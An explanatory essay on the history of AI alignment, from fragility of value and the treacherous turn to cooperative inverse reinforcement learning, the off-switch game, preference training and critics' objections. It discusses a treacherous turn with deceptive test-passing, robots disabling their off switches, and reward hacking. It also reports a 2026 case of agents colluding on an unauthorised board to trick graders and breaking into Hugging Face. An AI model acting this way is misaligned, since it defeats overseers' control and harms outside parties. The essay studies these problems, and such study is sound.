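| √x + √y | 14.1 | 10 |
| √x × √y | 50 | 0 |

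The mistake removes 29 per cent of the possible value if the goods add, and all of it if they multiply. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a few human values combine by multiplication. Happiness and variety might, but it is much less obvious that a future without, say, a sense of humour would be worthless.

People's values also differ, so if every small difference were disastrous, each person should expect almost nothing of value from a future that someone else designed. The danger is greatest when one agent controls all 100 units, because if several agents with different values share them, none can spend everything on x. The fragility of value is therefore a much stronger reason for alarm if one system also has a decisive strategic advantage.

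### Getting exactly what you ask for

In many old stories, someone gets the wish they stated rather than the one they intended. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered for ever. Yudkowsky wrote a modern version, now on Read the Sequences, about the Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until it gets an outcome that suits its user. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so he makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body far from the centre.

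The device needs neither malice nor intelligence to produce this result. Suppose a firefighter originally had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her 30 metres away, and an explosion had a 1 in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the device accepts the rescue only one time in a million but always accepts the explosion, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. If it treats all distances over 20 metres as equally good, the rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. This less ambitious wish is safer, but it still doesn't require her to be alive.

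Yudkowsky then gave the user a button to press if he regretted the result, and set the device to avoid any future in which the user pressed it. A falling beam killed the user before he could reach the button.

The paperclip example describes the same kind of mistake involving an intelligent machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a less familiar case, in which an AI's makers train it to make people smile.

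| Step | Paperclips | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| What the makers want | A steady supply for their customers | Happy people |
| What they specify | As many paperclips as possible | Whatever matches pictures of smiling people |
| Orthogonality | The machine may know that nobody wants so many, but its goal does not mention wants | It may know that a tiny model of a face feels nothing, but its goal does not mention feelings |
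| Instrumental convergence | It has reasons to acquire metal and computers and to stop people switching it off | It has the same reasons, with material for faces in place of metal |
| What it does while weak | It runs the factory well | It tells people jokes |
| What it does when strong | It turns the Earth into paperclips, people included | It fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces |

Asking for a limited number of paperclips would not necessarily fix the problem. Bostrom considered a machine with the goal of making exactly 32. After making them, it could keep using resources to check its work, as long as checking had no downside. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, and each check removes 99 per cent of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.00099, the second by about 0.00001 and the third by about 0.0000001. The gain shrinks but never reaches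 zero. In Burden's version, the machine makes a million paperclips and has an incentive to turn the whole planet into equipment for counting them.

If each check carried a penalty equal to that of a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the machine would stop after two checks. So limited goals are safer than the example may suggest, provided the makers can set a penalty for damaging each thing the machine might damage. That is hard for the same reason it is hard to list everything people value.

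### Why good behaviour might prove little

Bostrom thought that testing an AI before trusting it with anything important, as most people would, could fail badly. A machine whose only goal was to calculate pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying humanity, he wrote, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". In *Superintelligence* he called this the treacherous turn.

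The chess robot shows how this could happen without any change of goal. Suppose the robot is still weak, so its attempts to disable the switch fail half the time, and its owner turns it off for good after a failure. It can expect 490 games if it tries to disable the switch and 900 if it doesn't. Once it is strong enough to succeed every time, it can again expect 980 games by resisting.

Tests may catch misaligned systems that are clumsy but miss those that are patient. For example, a developer's new system might be equally likely to be aligned, misaligned and clumsy, or misaligned and patient. If a clumsy system passes each test 80 per cent of the time and the other two kinds always pass, then after 20 passes the chance that the system is clumsy falls from 33 per cent to less than 1 per cent. However, the system is still as likely to be misaligned and patient as it is to be aligned.

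Yudkowsky's example of an AI that seeks smiles shows that a system could pass the tests without biding its time or deceiving anyone. While the AI is weak, pleasing people may really be the best way to get smiles, and it gains an easier way only later.

The argument is more convincing as a warning about testing than as a prediction that there would be no signs of trouble. Moderately capable machines would probably misjudge their chances of resisting successfully, and some would try too early and get caught. But developers might then train away the visible misbehaviour without changing the goal.

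### Asking the machine to work it out

If people can't write their values down, a sufficiently intelligent machine might be able to work them out. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished a person's volition from the decision that person makes. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to get box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become a person without hatred. If the machine predicts that the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, it does not count the murder as part of his volition.

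Such predictions become less reliable the further they go from the real Fred, and Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of the problem:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how much it contradicts itself.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The machine would act on wishes that many people shared strongly and clearly. A strong preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing something would take much less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the machine would ask a programmer or shut itself down. He meant the scheme only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

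In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the broader term "indirect normativity" for giving a machine a way to find out what to value instead of a finished list of values. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better placed than its makers to work this out. Extrapolated volition is one version. Another is to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right, which avoids deciding whose wishes count but might require things that hardly anybody wants. It also works only if there are moral facts to discover. A compromise would have the machine follow people's extrapolated wishes as long as they are morally permissible.

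Yudkowsky acknowledged that these proposals leave much unsolved. Programmers would still have to choose the initial definition of volition, and different choices might lead to different final definitions. He thought some of the remaining problems might be impossible or badly posed. Burden asks how much agreement would count as coherence. Petersen points out that it is unclear how to determine a system's values from its physical or computational structure, although Yudkowsky's machine would need to do something like this with human brains.

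Peter Eckersley, a researcher at the Partnership on AI, argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that there may be no acceptable single formula for an AI to maximise. He drew on theorems by ethicists who tried to define what makes an outcome good for a population and found that every definition violated some strong intuition. For example, a machine that adds up everyone's welfare ranks two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each above ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each. A machine that maximises average welfare counts the birth of a very happy child as a loss whenever everyone else is slightly happier. The theorems are a serious obstacle to a machine that maximises a single formula, but less of one to a machine that stays uncertain and leaves such choices open.

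Indirect normativity is still an improvement on a fixed list, because the machine might discover some of its makers' mistakes. But the makers must state the procedure correctly and get the machine to follow it, which is itself a problem of giving a machine the right goal. Researchers later tried a more modest form of the idea, in which a system learns a reward from human behaviour.

### From a possible danger to a likely one

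The KIT map combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence with the premise that a superintelligence could seize all of Earth's resources, and concludes that it would probably do so. None of these premises gives the probability that a superintelligence's goals would be bad. Developers do not pick a goal at random from all possible goals, just as engineers do not pick an aircraft at random from all possible arrangements of metal.

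Yudkowsky's claims that human values are complex and fragile are meant to show that well-meaning developers would probably fail to give an AI those values. Engineers also failed at first, but they learned from crashes. His defenders can reply that developers would get no second attempt if the first AI to go seriously wrong already had a decisive strategic advantage. The likelihood of catastrophe then depends on how many mistakes developers can find while they can still correct them, which nobody can work out by classifying possible minds.

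Instrumental convergence also assumes an agent that plans towards a fairly stable goal. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, took Omohundro to be describing existing kinds of AI. He had limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, but he expected systems of almost any design to become rational planners.

Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis might pay $10 for each move and end up back where they started, $30 poorer. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013, on his website Self-Aware Systems) derives the drives from the behaviour of a rational system that maximises expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted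 by their probability.

Bostrom did not find the argument from waste convincing in general. An agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Humans are quite capable without maximising a consistent goal. Agents do face pressure to become consistent, but this doesn't show that every powerful AI would become the planner Omohundro described.

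Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically opposed the case for existential risk. Their reconstruction of that case begins with the difficulty of saying what people want and does not use orthogonality. They also examined three objections popular in the media. One was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and they found no evidence that such talk had caused the boom in AI investment.

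Other philosophers had begun to test the individual steps. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but found no general tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. Christian Tarsney was a little more sympathetic in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but concluded that the claim is often of little use for predicting what an agent will do unless one knows what the agent wants. It is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Bostrom had conceded something similar in 2012, arguing that agents with rivals or poor technology might not find more resources worth acquiring.

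The biggest change since 2014 is in how machines acquire human concepts. The user in Yudkowsky's example had to define a rescue with a photograph and a measure of distance. The language models of the 2020s learned the concept from their training text, and most could explain why blowing up the building was not what he meant. Some critics concluded that the argument from complexity had failed. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that he had written about how much information a machine's goal must contain, and had never claimed that a superintelligence could not understand people. His 2004 proposal supports this account, because it relies on a machine that can predict what people would want.

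A machine can understand human values without pursuing them. But if a trained system already has a good model of those values, developers no longer have to write them down. They only have to make the system act on its model, which may be much easier. Training could instead produce a system that pursues whatever people approve of when they are checking, and that failure would be hard to notice.

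## How value alignment became a machine learning problem

Before 2014, most machine learning researchers could ignore the argument about goals because it came largely from outside their field and in words they didn't use. Russell and others then gave the problem a new name, and researchers turned parts of it into equations and tests. By 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind were running experiments on a version of the problem.

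### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

An engineer working on photo software in 2014 had little reason to think that Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" or Bostrom's "control problem" concerned him. Russell's phrase was closer to ordinary engineering. He used it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the essay website Edge, which the Future of Humanity Institute quoted at length. A machine makes decisions by maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that its designer supplies. If the score leaves something out, Russell wrote, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme value. For example, a self-driving car whose only objective is to minimise travel time would drive as fast as it could, even if this endangered pedestrians.

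Engineers could accept this without believing in superintelligence, since they routinely write objectives and know how those objectives go wrong. One of Russell's slides in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* reads, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" He wanted engineers to treat alignment as part of building AI, much as containment is part of fusion research.

The new name also suited officials and funders. Russell said that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and in another essay for Edge he pointed out that companies would have to solve the problem anyway to sell domestic robots and self-driving cars. So a government could support the work without restricting anyone. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project gave more than $5.5 million for a centre at Berkeley led by Russell, where value alignment was a main subject, according to the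 Future of Life Institute.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI adopted Russell's phrase and later dropped "value" from it. Arbital used "value alignment" for one part of the problem, matching an AI's preferences to human ones, and "AI alignment" for the whole problem. The broader term also covers a machine that does one limited task and stops, or one that accepts correction, even if it knows little about human values. Arbital compared alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction. It rejected the term "AI safety" on the grounds that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges from falling down.

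The word then spread to problems Yudkowsky had not had in mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts biased algorithms in policing, health care and mortgage lending as cases of value misalignment. Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, starts with present-day failures like these and works up to superintelligence. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) explains, Russell treats them all as cases of a system doing what people tell it to do instead of what they want.

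That is a good way to introduce the subject, but it can mislead, because a biased lending system may do exactly what the lender wants. In that case the fault lies with the lender, and better methods of specifying goals would not help the applicants.

### Learning the goal by watching

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns to maximize the total. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. Russell's AI textbook gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt on the floor and picks it up again.

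In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what somebody does and estimates the reward that would explain it. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning might learn that the owner values coffee.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. Somebody who loses a game of chess may be a poor player trying to win or a good one trying to lose, and the moves alone don't show which. The program therefore needs some assumption about how rationally people act.

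In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and three Berkeley colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, found two further flaws in copying a person's reward. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot would want coffee for itself instead of learning to bring it to its owner. The second is that people who go about their business efficiently are poor teachers. An owner who wants the robot to make coffee should show it where the spare beans are, even on a morning when she doesn't need them. The paper therefore models alignment as a two-player game in which the person and the robot are on the same side.

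| Method | Who knows the reward? | Who acts? | What is the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The designer, who writes the rule | The machine | The highest total reward for the machine |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The person | The person, while the machine watches | A good estimate of the person's reward |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person; the machine has only probabilities | Both, and each sees what the other does | The highest total reward for the person |

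In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially thinks that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

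Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, where a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable from a single demonstrated path. The robot did better afterwards when the demonstrator visited several good spots to teach it than when the demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The result held across 500 randomly chosen rewards, but the demonstrators were programs, and real people may not teach as well.

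Finding the best joint strategy also assumes that someone can program both players, which the paper describes as "clearly infeasible in reality". Even then, the calculation is very slow for all but small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially faster and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational person.

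Researchers still study the difference between a robot watching a person and a person teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal under two different goals, a robot that sees the action can't become certain which goal the person has, however rational she is. For example, a robot might think its owner is equally likely to want only tea or to be happy with either tea or coffee. If it sees her make tea, it can be only two-thirds sure that she wants only tea.

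### The off switch

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to disable its off switch, because it learns nothing about the value of chess from its owner's decision to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and the same colleagues asked what would change if the robot aimed to benefit its owner but wasn't sure how. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide.

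Suppose the robot thinks that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

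0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. A robot whose owner is wrong half the time does better to ignore her.

The limit depends on how confident the robot is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an infallible person | Deferring is better if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
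| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot should defer as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error is a reason to disable the switch. That isn't always a fault. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. The robot has more reason to defer to them than to people who err at the same rate whatever the stakes.

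Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because such a robot would be useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness. A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), found that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

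The result also depends on programmers getting the robot's initial beliefs right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which an error in those beliefs removes the robot's incentive to obey. If the programmers forget to allow for an action being harmful, the robot can only interpret an order to stop as a human mistake. Carey thought that obedience should instead depend on something small enough to verify, such as a single module of code.

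A similar difficulty arises even if the programmers make no mistakes. As the robot learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident and has less reason to defer, as the table shows. A robot might also disable its switch, learn what it needs to know in some other way, and only then decide. The game rules this out because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Arbital's list of open problems includes "fully updated deference", the question of what happens once a machine has learned all it can from people.

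So the model is a counterexample to the claim that any machine with a goal must resist being switched off, but it covers only a particular design. Today's language models do not contain an explicit list of possible human goals with a probability for each, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

### Five problems with a cleaning robot

In June 2016, the month the Berkeley group released its cooperative model, six researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that any machine learning laboratory could work on. They deliberately set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. They focused instead on accidents, meaning harm that a designer didn't intend, and used an office-cleaning robot as their example.

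| Problem | Where the error lies | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores everything except the task | Knock over a vase because it is in the way |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective often is too expensive | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
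| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error can do damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The new surroundings differ from the training ones | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that might break a vase to show why side effects are hard to prevent. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but she can't list everything else it might break. If she penalises every change to the room, the robot will try to stop other people from changing things too. She could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

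Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's power to affect its surroundings. One standard measure of that power counts how many different results a machine can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the machine little power, because it offers only two results. The penalty might also lead the robot to break the vase straight away, so that it could not break it later.

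The list made alignment respectable as engineering, since researchers could test each problem on a simulated robot and publish the result. It gave less support to the original argument, in which a mistake is catastrophic because nobody can correct it afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can be reprogrammed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) instead based its objection on real cases. It matched three of the five problems with such cases and examined aspects of them that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

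### Learning from comparisons

A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. Few people could write a formula for a backflip or steer a robot through one, but most can tell which of two attempts is better.

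The method repeats three steps:

1. The program acts, and the researchers cut its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the program trains to get a high score from it.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, R, and turns the scores into a prediction:

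probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the two clips' scores are equal, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if clip 1 scores one point more, and to 95 per cent if it scores three points more. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings used to predict who will win. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random.

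They first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. They used 5,500 comparisons on seven Atari games, with mixed results. The program did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded it for any progress towards overtaking. It never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

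Then they tried goals that had no formula. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright each time. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons. For an Atari game, the feedback took five hours of labour, which cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

This was good evidence that the method was practical, but each of the robotics results with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers judged the backflips themselves. Christiano and colleagues described their setup as an instance of the cooperative game in which the person can only state preferences. In practice it was much simpler than the game, because the program didn't reason about whether the person was trying to teach it.

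One failure especially relevant to alignment occurred when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, so the rally never ended. It had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but no person had judged. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. That works as long as people can see what is wrong with the program's behaviour, which is easy in Pong but much harder when it writes, say, ten thousand lines of code.

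### Whose values?

All these methods assume one person with one set of preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned groups with competing objectives only as a topic for future work. A commenter on *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had objected to Russell's phrase, arguing that human beings disagree with one another, so no machine could be aligned with all of them.

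In 2017 Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, made a related complaint on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. When she asked AI researchers what they meant by values, they usually said "the user's values", by which they meant preferences. She imagined an assistant called the BFF app that notices its user is stressed and cancels all her meetings, including the ones she needs to attend. An app that learned to serve a user who hated other people would be far worse. Roff thought that such a system needs to understand rights and duties so that it can refuse. She added that choosing whose preferences count is political, as disputes over algorithms in criminal sentencing already showed.

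A reader replied that most people's preferences include the welfare of others, so a system that modelled even one person properly would not act so selfishly. The reader added that a system could, without maximising anything, compare a proposed action with a large collection of cases that people had judged acceptable or not. The reply deals with the cancelled meetings, but the reader made an exception for extreme narcissists, and Roff worried most about malicious users.

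Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, broke the question down further. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, listed six things that an AI might align with. They would lead to different results if, for example, a man who is trying to give up smoking asked his assistant to get him some cigarettes:

- Instructions: it orders cigarettes, and perhaps far too many, because he didn't say how many.
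- Expressed intentions: it orders one packet of his usual brand.
- Revealed preferences: it has noticed that he smokes every evening, so it orders them before he asks.
- Informed preferences: it does what he would want if he were rational and knew all the facts, which probably means ordering nothing.
- Interests: it does whatever is best for his health and his life as a whole.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, which might mean respecting his choice but refusing to buy cigarettes for his young son.

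Gabriel found problems with each. What people choose may harm them or others, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want too little. Theft may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He favoured moral principles that leave room for people's wishes within limits, but someone has to choose those principles. Since people will go on disagreeing about morality, he thought the task was to find a fair way of choosing them, and that trying to find the one true moral theory and program it in was a mistake.

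Gabriel doubted that engineers could first learn to give a machine any goal reliably and load the right values later, because the two jobs may not be so separate. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, which suits a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness better than someone who thinks people have rights that no total can override.

Learning from comparisons has a built-in bias of this kind. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who compare two answers prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B. A single reward model fitted to all their choices gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B. A program that maximises the score will always choose A, so the people who prefer B never get it, even though nobody decided on majority rule.

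Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) noted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that technical work still mostly dealt with one person and one machine. That work is still worth doing, because a machine that can't follow one person's wishes can't follow a fair compromise between many. But success at it would not solve Bostrom's political problem. If a small group had a decisive strategic advantage and a perfectly obedient AI, everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill.

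### What became standard and what still went wrong

Preference training, which the 2017 experiment had used to teach backflips, turned out to matter far more for language. Researchers used it in 2020 to teach a language model to write better summaries, and OpenAI then used it to train models to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both projects and the 2017 experiment. After ChatGPT, training on human preferences became a standard stage in building commercial chatbots.

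The reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 has persisted. That year an OpenAI program playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, learned to circle endlessly and collect points without finishing the race. Russell proposed a theoretical remedy in slides from a January 2017 conference (Future of Life Institute, 2017). He said that a reward signal should count only as evidence about what people really want, so a machine that tampered with the signal would lose information and gain nothing. But developers still mostly train and test their systems on scores, and a system that learns to get a high score has no such reason to avoid tampering with the scoring.

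In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, much of the discussion there was about how to pass "impossible" challenges by tricking the program that marked the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how that program worked.

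This is the cleaning robot's mistake on a much larger scale, and the victim was a company that had nothing to do with the test. It also fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, since the agents needed no malice towards Hugging Face to treat its systems as a means to a better score. Preference training might not have helped, because a program, rather than a person, scored the agents.

The investigation was narrow. Redwood Research says nearly all the data came from one week, 7 to 13 July, and its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the practice began at least a month before the agents attacked another company.

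## Machine learning researchers' objections and the replies

Many people who built AI systems in the 2010s rejected the case for catastrophe, but they disagreed with different parts of it. Some thought superintelligence was too far away to prepare for. Others thought that a sudden takeoff couldn't happen, that machines would not seek power, or that engineers would deal with safety as they went along. Critics who studied AI's social effects objected that the discussion drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

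### Too early to prepare

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection about timing. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he didn't know how to do anything productive about it now.

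His evidence was the weakness of the systems he knew. Translation programs had processed almost every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng added that nearly all the value of deep learning came from hand-labelled examples, which were scarce. He believed that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". At a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, he said that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

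Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He later argued that people overestimated the technology because they assumed that a program that performs a task has the knowledge a person doing it would have. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee presumably also knows what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat one, but a program that produces the same caption may lack this knowledge.

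A more official version of this objection appeared in September 2016, in the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the AAAI panel. Seventeen people, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, including its transport, health care and policing. They found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought that machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own were unlikely in the near future. Bostrom had never said that the threat was imminent, so he could have accepted the Stanford panel's finding without changing his argument. The same month, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled his colleagues on how far away superintelligence was.

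Stuart Russell replied that it can be right to start early on a distant problem. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting. He thought a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe was a better comparison than overpopulation. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections, Yampolskiy (2021) made the related point that safety might take longer to develop than superintelligence.

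Suppose preparation takes 30 years and superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. On average it would arrive in a century, but there is a 26 per cent chance that it arrives before preparation is finished, even if work starts today. If work starts in 20 years, the chance is 39 per cent. Even if superintelligence is 500 years away on average, the two chances are 6 and 10 per cent. To justify waiting, Ng needed to be confident that superintelligence would not come early, not just that it would probably come late.

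Ng also claimed that nobody could do useful work yet, and the arithmetic does not refute that. If the first 20 years of research produce nothing, starting early has no benefit. Some evidence supports his claim. Developers have never been able to turn Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for extrapolating human wishes into a method, while learning from comparisons became standard because researchers could test it on working neural networks. But they ran those tests just two years after Ng's interview.

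Later progress has weakened this objection more than any other. The language models of the 2020s translate well and learn mostly from unlabelled text. In his written answer, Ng had listed learning without labels among the breakthroughs that researchers hoped for, and admitted that none of them could predict when it would come. That admission is hard to reconcile with predicting a wait of centuries. An ordinary chatbot could now pass Brooks's frisbee test. None of this shows that superintelligence is close, but it is no longer reasonable to ignore the subject on the grounds that superintelligence is hundreds of years away.

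Neither Ng nor Brooks has changed sides. In 2023 Ng still said he couldn't see how AI would cause human extinction, and he accused large companies of encouraging the fear to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he scores every January. One is that no robot will seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. This forecast concerns robots in the physical world, where progress has been slower than in language, so the success of chatbots doesn't refute it.

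### Whether intelligence can explode

François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote Keras, a popular program for building neural networks, went further than Ng and denied that a takeoff could happen. His essay of November 2017, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", makes roughly this argument:

1. No method can beat random guessing on all possible problems, so intelligence is always specialised. A human brain is good at being human, and an octopus's brain at being an octopus.
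2. A mind also needs a suitable body and upbringing. Children who grow up without human contact may never learn to speak.
3. People's surroundings limit what they can do with their intelligence. Most people with very high IQs do not achieve anything extraordinary, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would not even have learned to read.
4. It takes a whole civilisation to invent something like AI, and civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years.
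5. That process has not exploded, because whenever one part improves, another holds it back. Physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

Yudkowsky answered almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem behind the first step is true, he wrote, but it averages over every conceivable world, and in most of those the future has no connection with the past. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. One of his examples was an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After h heads and t tails, it gives

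probability of heads next = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next throw will be heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. The rule can learn any bias without knowing it in advance, though on a fair coin it does no better than guessing. People are more general still, because they can also learn the order of the throws. If the coin keeps repeating one head and two tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every throw.

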